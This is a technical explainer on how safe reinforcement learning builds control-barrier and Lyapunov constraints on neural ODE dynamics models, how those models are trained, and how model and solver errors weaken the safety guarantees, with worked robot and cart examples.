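# Neural ODE Dynamics Models in Safe Reinforcement Learning: How Safety Constraints Are Built on Them and How Model Error Weakens Them

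## Why does safe reinforcement learning need a model of the system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state, such as the position and speed of a robot, picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how good the outcome was. The rule that assigns actions to states is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

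A reinforcement learning agent can start without knowing how its surroundings work because it learns from its mistakes. Mistakes in a video game do no physical damage, but a robot that learns to walk by falling can break its parts. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives hardware damage as a reason to make training safer, although its own experiments all run in simulation. The reward can also encourage unsafe behavior. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which makes it more likely to hit something.

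Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train and run policies without accidents. One family of methods adds a model, a neural network that predicts how the machine's state will change, and uses its predictions to rule out dangerous actions before the machine tries them.

### A budget for harm, or a limit at every state

Much of the field considers a policy safe if it keeps the expected discounted sum of costs over a trajectory below a limit d, where each step's cost is zero if nothing bad happens. This formulation is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses it. It suits wear, energy use or discomfort, which are tolerable only in small amounts.

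A limit on expected discounted cost is poorly suited to preventing collisions. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, the discount is 0.99 per step and the budget is 0.5. A policy that crashes at step 100 in every run has an expected cost of 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37, which is within the budget.

The alternative is a constraint that must hold at every state the system visits. Zhao, He and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. An average over time cannot capture that rule, because a single violation is a failure. However, a per-step constraint becomes a cumulative one if the cost counts violations without a discount over a finite run and the budget is zero (*FISAR*, 2020).

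Methods also differ in when the constraint starts to apply. Some produce a policy that is safe only once training has converged, and accept violations before then. Such methods are often no use on a physical machine. Wendl and colleagues argue that poor performance is tolerable during learning, but safety has to hold in every episode, including the first, when the program has the least information about its surroundings.

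### The barrier condition

To constrain every state a system visits, control engineers first describe the acceptable states with a function h of the state x that is at least zero at acceptable states and negative elsewhere. For a robot that must keep clear of a pillar, h could be the distance to the pillar minus the required clearance. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, which is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance of the safe set.

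Checking that h is positive right now achieves little. A car one metre from a wall at full speed passes the check. The condition has to concern where the state is heading, and Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set with a regular boundary exactly when h is not falling at any point of that boundary. A controller that relied on this alone could ignore the danger until it reached the edge. Forbidding h to fall anywhere is the obvious repair and far too strict, because the robot could then never approach the wall at all. The modern condition sits between the two:

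dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, although the general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. If there is always an available input that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function (CBF).

Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in the safe set, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. They also show that if noise pushes the system out, the condition drives it back toward the safe set, because h is negative outside the set, which makes the right-hand side positive and forces h to rise. Finally, they show that the condition is, in one sense, no stricter than it has to be. If the safe set is closed and bounded and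 some smooth controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the general form of the condition there.

### A robot and a wall

A robot stands at distance p from a wall and drives towards it at a commanded speed u. Take h = p, so that the safe set is everything on the near side of the wall. The distance shrinks at the speed of driving, dp/dt = −u, and the barrier condition becomes −u ≥ −αp, or

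u ≤ αp

The condition lowers the robot's speed limit as the robot approaches the wall. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.5 metres per second at 0.5 metres, and 1 centimetre per second at 1 centimetre.

Under this limit p never reaches zero in finite time. To see why, consider the product of p and e^(αt). Its rate of change is e^(αt) multiplied by (dp/dt + αp), and the speed limit keeps that bracket at zero or above. The product therefore never drops below its starting value p₀, which means that

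p(t) ≥ p₀e^(−αt)

The right-hand side is positive at every finite time. A robot that starts two metres away and always drives as fast as the limit allows is 1.3 centimetres from the wall after five seconds and about a tenth of a millimetre from it after ten. It never touches. (An engineer who wants more room than that can set h to p minus 20 centimetres, and the same argument protects the gap.)

A digital controller does not act continuously. It picks an input, holds it for a short interval, then picks another, and for such systems the condition has a discrete form:

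h(next) ≥ (1 − κ)h(now), with 0 < κ ≤ 1

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to steer a mobile robot through narrow passages. If the robot starts in the safe set and every input satisfies the inequality, it stays there at every later step. Smaller values of κ keep the robot further from the boundary. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) notes that after k steps h is at least (1 − κ)^k times its initial value, so its lower bound shrinks exponentially, as in continuous time.

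For the robot and the wall, with a control interval of Δt, the next distance is p − uΔt and the limit becomes u ≤ κp/Δt. With κ = 0.1 and an interval of a tenth of a second, this is u ≤ p, the same rule as before. The ceiling on κ keeps the robot from hitting the wall between decisions. If an engineer chose α = 20 per second and applied the continuous formula only every tenth of a second, κ would in effect be 2. The robot could then set off at 20 metres per second from one metre away and hit the wall before the next decision.

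### Getting somewhere

A robot that never moves satisfies every one of these limits. Progress towards a goal needs a second kind of condition, and control theory has had one for much longer. A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and some input can always make it decrease, for instance so that

dV/dt ≤ −βV

for a positive constant β. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy: a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. The argument that kept p above a decaying exponential now keeps V below one.

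The two conditions can conflict. Suppose the robot should park half a metre from the wall, with V = (p − 0.5)² and β = 2. While the robot is further away than that, the Lyapunov condition is u ≥ p − 0.5, which is compatible with the barrier limit u ≤ p. If the goal is instead half a metre behind the wall, the Lyapunov condition becomes u ≥ p + 0.5, and no speed satisfies both. The usual remedy, which Dawson and colleagues describe, is to let the controller violate the Lyapunov condition with a penalty while keeping the barrier condition strict. The robot then sacrifices progress toward the goal to stay safe, and it can get stuck when no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

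### When the input does not show up

The wall example is easy partly because the input is a speed. Motors and brakes produce forces, which change speed first and position only afterwards. Let the robot's input be its acceleration a towards the wall, and v its speed. Then dh/dt = −v, so the input no longer appears in the barrier condition. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that whether the condition holds then depends entirely on the system's natural dynamics, and no input can affect it at that instant.

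Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, study the same problem for a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. They define the relative degree of h as the number of times one must differentiate h before the input appears. The relative degree is one for the robot with a speed command, and two for the car and the robot with an acceleration command. In discrete time, the corresponding number is how many steps ahead one must predict to see the input's effect on h. According to Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, most mechanical systems with realistic safety requirements have a relative degree above one.

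Xiao and Belta's solution is to stack the condition. Define a second function, ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, and impose a barrier condition on ψ in its turn. For the robot ψ is α₁p − v, and the condition dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ works out as

a ≤ α₁α₂p − (α₁ + α₂)v

With both constants at 1 per second, a robot two metres away and moving at one metre per second may hold its speed but not increase it. One metre away at the same speed, it must brake at one metre per second squared.

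This narrows the guarantee to states in which both h and ψ are at least zero. A robot ten centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at one metre per second is therefore still in the safe set, but the guarantee does not cover it. The brakes may also be too weak to produce the deceleration that the formula prescribes. Xiao and Belta try to manage this conflict by tuning the functions that correspond to α₁ and α₂.

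### Where the model comes in

All of these limits rest on a step that is easy to overlook. To get from dh/dt ≥ −αh to u ≤ αp, the derivation used the equation dp/dt = −u. That equation is a statement about the robot. It holds if the wheels grip, the floor is level and the motor delivers the commanded speed. In general, for a system with dynamics dx/dt = F(x, u), the chain rule gives

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · F(x, u)

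where ∇h is the gradient of h. An engineer can often write down h from geometry. F is physics, and it sits inside every barrier condition and every Lyapunov condition. The discrete versions hide it in the word "next": computing h(next) requires a prediction of the next state. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, make this their reason for learning a model, since a relative degree of r calls for predictions of the next r states.

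A controller needs a model even when it has sensors, because it must compare how fast p would fall under different commands before choosing one. A range finder can measure only how fast p is falling under the present command.

Some methods pursue safety without a model. Zhao, He and colleagues review a 2020 method called Conservative Safety Critics, in which a second network estimates from experience how likely an action is to lead to a violation, and the program draws new actions until it finds one whose estimate is below a threshold. They object that an imperfect estimate weakens the guarantee. The network also has to learn from examples of danger, which the method is meant to avoid. Safe reinforcement learning in the broad sense therefore doesn't need a model of the dynamics, but a barrier condition does, and the proof that the system stays in the safe set depends on that condition. Classical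 versions of the proof assume that F is known exactly, but a learned F̂ contains errors.

### Neural ODEs and their rivals

For many machines, nobody can write F down accurately. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) work with a surgical robot, where the friction between needle and tissue and the forces of cutting are very hard to derive from first principles. They instead use a neural ordinary differential equation to learn the dynamics from recorded demonstrations.

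An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes, and solving it gives the state over time. In a neural ODE, a neural network F̂(x, u) computes this rate from the state x and the input u. F̂ is a vector field, meaning that it assigns a direction and speed of change to every combination of state and input. To predict a future state, a numerical solver starts from the current state, uses the network to compute the rate of change, moves the state a small step at that rate, and repeats until it reaches the time of interest. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea as a replacement for the stacked layers of a deep network and also applied it to data that arrive at irregular times.

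A neural ODE suits barrier conditions partly because these conditions contain a rate of change, which is what F̂ represents. A controller can put F̂ directly into ∇h · F̂ without having to derive the rate from predicted positions. Hu and colleagues call the continuous-time form essential for this reason. The solver can also integrate over uneven intervals, which is useful because real controllers may log data after 8 milliseconds and then after 13. Pan and colleagues count this as an advantage for learning while a robot flies. However, *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) notes that the training data are still discrete observations, so the model's accuracy at time steps finer than those in the data still has to be established.

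Safety conditions can also be built on a discrete-time model. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) reports that most model-based reinforcement learning works in discrete time, usually with a one-step network that maps the current state and input to the next state. Its prediction gives h(next) directly, and the network can also be used for continuous-time conditions. *V-OCBF* (2025) fits a network to one-step transitions and uses it to evaluate the derivatives in its barrier condition. *Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts the next state, subtracts the current one and divides by the time step, after finding that training a network on measured rates of change was unstable. A plain one-step network is less flexible than a continuous-time model, because it is tied to the interval between its training samples.

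Other models also estimate their own uncertainty. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value and a spread, which is narrow near past data and wide far from them. Zhao, He and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Cheng and others that starts from a known approximate model, uses a Gaussian process to learn the dynamics that model misses, and puts both into a barrier condition. They warn that the method's safety depends on how well the predicted spread matches the true errors, and that it is hard to extend to general nonlinear systems with many dimensions. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and the disagreement among them gives a rougher measure of uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues need a probabilistic model like these because their method plans for the worst case within the model's estimated uncertainty. The tutorial by Drgoňa, Nghiem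 and colleagues (2025), *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, covers other options, including sparse regression, which looks for a short formula that fits the data.

A plain neural ODE predicts a single rate of change, with no estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. Hu and colleagues remark that few studies have tried to quantify this uncertainty, which is a serious gap when a safety condition depends on the model.

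### During training or at run time

A designer who has a model and a safety condition still has to decide where to apply the condition. One option is to apply it during policy training. The learning algorithm maximises reward subject to the barrier and Lyapunov conditions, evaluated on predicted states, and the finished policy should then satisfy them on its own. Zhao, Miao and colleagues do this for a robot that shares its space with people. Their constraints hold on average over sampled states, which is weaker than holding at each one, and a policy still in training may not satisfy them yet.

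The other option is a safety filter, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as a supervisory scheme that monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failures. In the barrier version, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each control step to find the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition. In the robot and wall example, the filter can do this without a solver. With α = 1 per second and the robot one metre from the wall, it leaves a proposed speed of 0.4 metres per second unchanged and reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 metres per second to 1.

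A filter can work with proposed actions from any source. Hu and colleagues apply theirs to policies learned by reinforcement learning and by imitating experts, and to a conventional path follower. Pan and colleagues use one without reinforcement learning, on a 38-gram quadrotor that tracks a fixed figure-eight. The filter in *Safety with Agency* corrects a human racing driver. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics as a neural ODE, then a controller by imitation, then the barrier. It keeps safety as a constraint that the controller solves for online instead of a term in the training loss.

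A designer can combine the two options, and can run a filter while the policy is still learning, as in the method of Cheng et al. The filter can then protect the machine from the first episode onward, including when the policy is at its worst. However, the model is also least accurate at the start, unless the designer has already trained it on data from another controller.

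## How is a neural ODE trained on a controller's data?

Training a neural ODE means adjusting the weights of the network F̂ until its predicted states match those of a real system. The data come from a log of the system's state x and input u at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on.

### From a log to a loss

Consider a cart with speed v. Drag slows it, a motor pushes it, and its true dynamics are

dv/dt = −v + u

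where u is the acceleration that the motor would produce without drag. The training program has no access to this equation. It has only the log and a network F̂(v, u) whose weights start at random values.

The program takes a recorded state x(k), holds the recorded input u(k) constant until the next sample, and integrates:

x̂(k+1) = x(k) + ∫ F̂(x̂(t), u(k)) dt, from t(k) to t(k+1)

A digital controller holds its input in just this way, and Martinez Alvarez, Roșca and Fălcuțescu (2020), in *DyNODE*, make the same assumption.

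The solver approximates the integral. Euler's method, the simplest, multiplies the rate at the start of the interval by the interval's length. If the cart coasts at 2 metres per second and the network is already correct, the rate is −2, and Euler's method predicts 1.8 metres per second after a tenth of a second, while the exact answer is 1.8097. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) evaluates the network four times per step, once at the start, twice in the middle and once at the end, and takes a weighted average of the results. Its error here is less than a millionth of a metre per second.

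The last step computes the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch between predicted and recorded states. The program can predict one step ahead from each recorded state, or it can start from one recorded state and feed the model its own predictions for several steps, which is called a rollout. The loss over a rollout penalises small errors that push the prediction steadily in one direction.

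Rollouts also help with sensor noise. Suppose the speed sensor has an error of 1 centimetre per second and samples arrive every 0.02 seconds. Two consecutive readings then give the acceleration with an error of about 0.7 metres per second squared, because the program divides a small error by a very short time. Readings ten steps apart reduce the error to about 0.07, but the solver needs more computation and the average acceleration over ten steps contains less detail.

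### Computing the gradient

Training then changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, name two ways to compute these derivatives.

The direct way to train a neural ODE is to differentiate through the solver. A solver only adds, multiplies and evaluates the network, so standard software can apply the chain rule backwards through every operation. The software must keep the intermediate results of every network evaluation in memory until it has finished, and *Conditional Generative Modeling for Images, 3D Animations, and Video* (2023) identifies this high memory use as the method's drawback. A one-second prediction with RK4 and steps of 0.02 seconds takes 200 network evaluations.

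The adjoint method avoids this storage. It defines a(t), the adjoint, as the derivative of the loss L with respect to the state at time t. In other words, a(t) measures how much the loss would change if something nudged the state at that moment. At the end of the prediction, a follows directly from the loss. Its earlier values obey a differential equation of their own,

da/dt = −(∂F̂/∂x)ᵀ a

which the solver integrates backwards in time. The gradient for the weights θ accumulates along the way:

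dL/dθ = ∫ (∂F̂/∂θ)ᵀ a dt

The solver recomputes the states during the same backward pass, so it doesn't need to store them. *Continuous Learned Primal Dual* (2024) notes that the method treats the solver as a black box.

The formula can be checked on a model with a single weight, F̂ = θx, for which x(T) = x(0)e^(θT) at the end time T. The adjoint equation gives a(t) = a(T)e^(θ(T−t)). Since ∂F̂/∂θ = x, the integrand is a(t)x(t), which equals a(T)x(T) at every time, so the integral is T·a(T)·x(T). Differentiating x(T) with respect to θ and multiplying by a(T) gives the same result.

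Chen and colleagues credit the adjoint method for continuous-time networks to proposals from 1988 and 1995, which they say nobody had demonstrated in practice. According to *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series* (2020), the method's advantage is that its memory use does not grow with the length of the prediction, whereas direct differentiation needs memory in proportion to that length.

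*Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* (2021) compared direct differentiation with the adjoint method on two physical systems. The adjoint method used less than a seventh of the memory but took more than twice as long per training iteration, and the trained models had similar long-term errors. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, the adjoint method reduced memory from 694 to 94 mebibytes and increased the time per iteration from 105 to 276 milliseconds. For the Cahn–Hilliard equation, which describes how a mixture separates, it reduced memory from 3,047 to 94 mebibytes and increased the time from 425 to 942 milliseconds.

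Solving backwards in time can also lose accuracy, because some systems are stable in only one direction of time, as *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series* warns. The cart is one of them, because drag shrinks any error in its speed as time runs forward, but solving backwards multiplies that error by e every second, or by about 22,000 over ten seconds.

Neither the memory used by direct differentiation nor the error from solving backward matters much for the short predictions common in safe reinforcement learning. Over ten steps of 0.02 seconds, direct differentiation with RK4 stores only 40 evaluations, and an error in the cart's speed grows by 22% during the backward solve.

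### From prediction to control

Martinez Alvarez and colleagues adapted neural ODEs to reinforcement learning by adding the action as an input to the network. They collected data with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, and trained on whole rollouts with mean absolute error as the loss. They tested 200-step predictions on six simulated control tasks. With little data, both the Euler and RK4 versions of the model predicted better than an ordinary network on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. With more data, both versions matched or beat the ordinary network.

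This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the differential equation, because the ordinary network was trained only on single steps. Some of the improvement may come from training on rollouts, which is also possible with a discrete-time model.

Martinez Alvarez and colleagues used the model's predictions to improve the learning algorithm's estimates of future reward, but had no safety constraints. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier combinations of neural ODEs and reinforcement learning left out safety and stability. Their algorithm, NLBAC, instead uses the model's predictions in barrier and Lyapunov conditions.

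### Three ways to train the model

NLBAC trains its model on data from the policy while the policy is still learning. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* trains its racing model on data generated with random inputs instead of a controller. Pan and colleagues train their drone model during flight, and its network learns only what a known physical model leaves out.

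| | NLBAC | Racing model | Drone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Replay buffer filled by the policy | Short runs with random inputs | Recent flight: 10 s in simulation, up to 60 s on hardware |
| Loss | Mean absolute error over h steps | Squared error in the rates, plus squared error over 10-step rollouts | Squared error one step ahead, plus a penalty on large weights |
| Network learns | All of F | All of F | The difference from a known model |
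| Retraining | Periodically, as the policy learns | None after the initial training | About twice a second |

**NLBAC** stores everything the system has experienced during training in a replay buffer. It draws sequences of h + 1 consecutive states from the buffer, with the inputs between them, predicts the last h states from the first, and averages the absolute errors. Absolute error gives less weight to occasional large mistakes than squared error. The policy update then uses the latest model to evaluate its constraints.

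The constraints need predictions of only one to three steps, depending on the task, so errors have little time to build up. The data also keep changing, which is a more serious difficulty. Early in training the buffer holds the clumsy movements of a bad policy, and later it also holds the smoother movements of a better one. As evidence of the model's accuracy, Zhao and colleagues cite a GitHub page that compares it with conventional networks.

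**The racing model.** Here the program draws initial states at random, draws throttle and steering values uniformly from the allowed range, and holds each value for a while with a little jitter. Control engineers call this open-loop excitation, because the inputs do not respond to the state. The loss is

Σ‖F̂(x, u) − dx/dt‖² + λ Σ‖x̂(k) − x(k)‖²

where λ sets the balance between the two sums, and each norm carries weights that put different quantities on a common scale. The first sum compares rates of change directly and needs no solver. The second compares ten-step rollouts, computed with RK4.

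For predictions one second ahead, the trained model's median position error was 8.5 centimetres, and its 95th-percentile error was 14.1 centimetres. At racing speeds of 3.5 to 4 metres per second, a car covers 8.5 centimetres in slightly more than one control period of 0.02 seconds.

The paper also tests the input Jacobian, the derivative of F̂ with respect to the inputs, which describes how a change in throttle or steering alters the car's motion. Its median relative error was 8.4%. The median cosine similarity between the learned and true Jacobians was 0.99998, an angle of about a third of a degree. The model therefore predicts the direction of an input's effect almost exactly, and most of the error is in the effect's size.

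These figures come from favourable conditions. The simulator supplied the true rates dx/dt, but no real car's sensors do. The paper suggests that on hardware one could estimate the rates from differences between recorded states, or drop the first sum and rely on the rollouts. Random throttle and steering, harmless in simulation, could also wreck a real car. The paper lists transfer to hardware as an open problem.

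A knowledge-based neural ODE combines a physical model that an engineer has already written with a network that accounts for what that model leaves out. In *KNODE-MPC*, Chee, Jiahao and Hsieh (2021) trained one in advance for a quadrotor and found that its predictions were more accurate than those of a Gaussian process model.

A model trained in advance cannot adapt to later changes, such as a drone losing half its mass in flight. Jiahao, Chee and Hsieh (2022), in *Online Dynamics Learning for Predictive Control with an Application to Aerial Robots*, simulated this loss, followed three seconds later by a jump to 133% of the original mass. Their program collects a short batch of data, 0.15 seconds long in these simulations, and trains a new small network on it with the adjoint method. It then adds this network to a queue of three, freezes the older ones, gives them exponentially decreasing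 weight, and discards the oldest. A longer batch would delay adaptation, and a shorter one would make the network more likely to fit noise.

Pan and colleagues keep the queue of three networks but train on a longer moving window. In simulation, each network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, which is small enough to retrain while the drone flies. On hardware, they use 64 neurons per layer and wait for at least 500 samples, about 4.2 seconds of flight, before training the first network. The controller always uses the last network to finish training, so its model lags behind changes in the wind. They track the remaining error with an uncertainty interval that they update in flight.

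### Why controller logs hide the effect of inputs

A model can fit a log perfectly and still be wrong about what the inputs do. Suppose the program knows that the cart obeys dv/dt = av + bu, and has to find a and b from a log in which the controller always applied u = −2v. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

dv/dt = av + bu, with u = −2v
dv/dt = (a − 2b)v

In the log, the speed decays at a rate of 3 per second, so a − 2b = −3. The true values, a = −1 and b = 1, satisfy this equation. So do a = −3 and b = 0, which would mean the motor has no effect, and a = −5 and b = −1, which would mean it pushes backwards. All three models predict the log without error, and more data from the same controller cannot distinguish them.

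The same problem affects any deterministic feedback law, linear or not. If u is a function of x, the log contains only one input for each state, so it has no data on what another input would have done there. Enforcing a barrier condition requires that information, because a safety filter has to choose an input that the controller did not propose.

The remedy is to vary the input in ways that the state does not determine. If the controller applies u = −2v + w, where w is random noise, the dynamics become

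dv/dt = (a − 2b)v + bw

and the response to w reveals b. How well it does so depends on the size of w. Suppose each measured acceleration has an error of 0.1 and the log holds 10,000 samples. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then gives b with a standard error of 0.1, or 10% of its true value. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to 0.1%.

Random excitation, as in the racing paper, leaves no feedback in the data. According to the paper, exciting the full range of inputs makes the input Jacobian identifiable. DyNODE's random policy has the same advantage.

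NLBAC's data fall in between. Its learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, draws actions at random around the policy's preferred action and keeps a minimum amount of randomness throughout. The policy also changes during training, so a replay buffer that mixes data from old and new policies gives more information about the inputs' effect than a log from the final policy alone. For example, if the cart's log contains some driving with u = −2v and some with u = −3v, it yields two equations, a − 2b = −3 and a − 3b = −4, and only the true values of a and b solve both.

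Jiahao and colleagues discard any batch in which the controller changed partway through, so that each batch reflects the latest controller. However, each batch then contains less information about the inputs' effects. A changing target, such as a point that the drone follows around a circle, restores some of this information because the input then depends on the target as well as the state.

Pan and colleagues largely avoid the problem. Their network takes only the state, so the effect of the control inputs always comes from the known physical model. This is reasonable for wind, which pushes the drone whatever its motors do. A payload, which they also mention as a source of model error, is harder to handle this way because the same thrust accelerates a heavier drone less.

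Suppose a load reduces the cart's true input effect to b = 0.8, while the known model still uses b = 1. Under u = −2v, the cart's speed now decays at a rate of 2.6 per second. The residual network reproduces this decay exactly by reducing the apparent drag from 1 to 0.6, so the error does not show up in the log. If a filter then brakes hard at 1 metre per second with u = −5, the model predicts a deceleration of 5.6 metres per second squared, but the cart achieves only 5.

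A model with this mistake could still predict data from the same controller accurately. A better test is to apply inputs the controller would not have chosen and check the response, or to measure the input Jacobian directly, as the racing paper does.

### Building known structure into the network

A designer who knows something about the system can build it into F̂ and leave less for the data to determine. The most common structure in this field is the control-affine form

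F̂(x, u) = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u

in which one network computes the drift f̂ and another the input effect ĝ. The input Jacobian is then simply ĝ(x), the same for small and large inputs. This form also makes the barrier condition linear in u, which keeps a safety filter's optimisation simple.

NLBAC uses the control-affine form for a wheeled robot and for a planar aircraft that takes off vertically. It does not use the form for a line of cars or a quadrotor simulated in a physics engine, to test learning without prior knowledge. The racing model cannot use the form because tyres saturate, so beyond a certain steering angle, more steering produces little extra sideways force. The form also does not fix poor identifiability. The cart's dynamics are control-affine, but the effects of drag and the motor still could not be separated using its log.

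Other structures come from physics. Nghiem and colleagues warn that an unstructured neural ODE may need too much data to be practical and may generalise poorly. They describe a universal differential equation for a group of coupled oscillators, which combines known terms with neural networks for the unknown ones. One network models each oscillator alone, and another models how a pair interacts. The trained model reproduced, at least qualitatively, the behaviour of groups with connections absent from its training data.

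Port-Hamiltonian networks build in the conservation of energy. Drgoňa and colleagues give the form

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu

where H is the system's energy, J describes how energy moves between its parts, R describes friction, and G describes how the inputs act. Networks represent all four. The construction J = S − Sᵀ forces J to be antisymmetric, and R = LLᵀ prevents R from ever adding energy. The energy then changes at the rate

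dH/dt = −∇Hᵀ R ∇H + ∇Hᵀ G u

because the term with J cancels. The first term on the right is never positive, so the stored energy cannot grow faster than the inputs supply it, whatever weights training produces.

This rules out one kind of absurd prediction, but the model's estimates of the system's energy, friction or control can still be wrong. Drgoňa and colleagues also note that such a network is not guaranteed to keep a resting point stable, even if the real system does.

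A looser option is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the model violates a physical law. Nghiem and colleagues describe such penalties for violations of Lyapunov stability conditions. A violation can still lower the total loss if it improves the fit to the data enough, so the law holds only approximately.

### Good predictions from a wrong vector field

The solver used in training can introduce an error of its own. Return to the cart, with samples every half second and one Euler step between samples. The exact change over half a second is

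v(next) = 0.607v + 0.393u

Euler's method predicts v + 0.5F̂(v, u). To match every sample, the network has to learn

F̂(v, u) = −0.787v + 0.787u

The network's predictions are then perfect for every speed and input, but the drag and motor effect it has learned are both 21% too weak. The errors in these rates cancel the solver's error. With one RK4 step, the learned rates are 1.0008 times the true ones instead of 0.787 times, an error of less than 0.1%.

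*ResNet After All?* (2020) demonstrated this effect in trained neural ODEs. With a solver step of one eighth, the model produced trajectories that crossed each other. Exact solutions of such a differential equation cannot cross, because the rate of change at each point determines a single path onward. The paper concludes that the vector field had adapted to the step size, and that the solver and network together formed a discrete-time model.

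The paper also proposes testing the trained model by running it with a more accurate solver. If F̂ describes a genuine continuous-time system, its accuracy should stay the same. The paper's small-step model passed. The cart's Euler model would fail, because with an exact solver it predicts that a coasting cart keeps 67% of its speed after half a second, when the true figure is 61%.

*On Fast Simulation of Dynamical System with Neural Vector Enhanced Numerical Solver* (2022) gives further evidence of this effect by exploiting it. It adds a network to a solver for known equations so that the solver can take larger steps. For a pendulum with a step of 0.1, the network learned the leading term of the solver's error. This is useful for fast simulation, but in a neural ODE it means that the learned dynamics include a correction for the solver when they should contain only the physics.

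How much this matters depends on how the controller uses the model. NLBAC's barrier conditions use predicted states at the next few samples. If the controller uses the same solver and time step as in training, errors in the rates can cancel, as they do for the cart. The racing filter puts F̂ and its input Jacobian directly into the constraint, so their errors do not cancel.

The racing model's first loss term helps here because it compares F̂ with true rates without using a solver, but on hardware an engineer would have to estimate those rates. Subtracting consecutive speeds and dividing by the interval gives the same rates the network would learn if trained with Euler's method. With 0.02 seconds between samples, the error is 1% for the cart and 18% for a motor with a time constant of 0.05 seconds. Rollouts with an accurate solver avoid this bias, which is a reason to keep them in the loss.

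A good solver doesn't make the learned model correct, though. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* proves a bound that splits the error of a simulated trajectory into the difference between the true and learned continuous-time trajectories and the numerical error of integrating the learned model. Smaller steps reduce only the numerical error. The rest depends on the data and the training.

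## How do predictions become constraints during policy training?

Neural ODE-based Lyapunov-Barrier Actor-Critic (NLBAC) adds a penalty to the policy's loss when predicted states break the barrier or Lyapunov condition. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside a network that estimates the future reward of an action (the critic). Other barrier-based methods also add barrier terms to their losses, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025).

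*Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) introduced BLAC, the predecessor of NLBAC. BLAC needed a known control-affine model of the system and used a Gaussian process to estimate what that model left out, whereas NLBAC learns the whole model from data.

### One training iteration

At each control step, NLBAC runs roughly this loop:

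1. Every so many steps, update the neural ODE on sequences from the replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of past states from the buffer.
3. Let the current policy choose an action at each of these states, and predict as many steps ahead as the relative degree.
4. Compute the barrier and Lyapunov terms from the predictions and add up the violations.
5. Update the critic, then change the policy's weights to increase reward and reduce violations.
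6. Every so many steps, increase the weight on any violations that remain.
7. Apply the policy's action to the real system and store the outcome.

The predictions use the current policy's actions instead of those in the buffer. The buffer records what happened after an older policy's action, so NLBAC needs a model to estimate the new action's effect.

The model also determines how the policy changes. For a one-step prediction x̂ and policy weights θ, the chain rule gives

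∂h(x̂)/∂θ = ∇h(x̂) · (∂x̂/∂u) · (∂u/∂θ)

The middle factor comes from the neural ODE and, over a short interval, is roughly the input Jacobian times the interval's length. NLBAC therefore depends on the model's estimate of how inputs affect the state, although it trains the model only to predict states. The cart model with b = −1, which fits its log perfectly, would give this factor the wrong sign. With a speed limit as the constraint, each update would then train the policy to accelerate when it should brake.

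### The barrier term

When the relative degree is one, the barrier term is

Φ₁(k) = h(x̂(k+1)) − h(x(k)) + κh(x(k))

and the condition is Φ₁ ≥ 0. This is the discrete barrier condition with a predicted state in place of the real one. Suppose the robot is one metre from the wall, κ is 0.1 and the control interval is a tenth of a second. If the policy chooses 1.5 metres per second, the predicted distance is 0.85 metres and Φ₁ is −0.05, which is a violation. At 0.8 metres per second the predicted distance is 0.92 metres and Φ₁ is 0.02, so there is no penalty.

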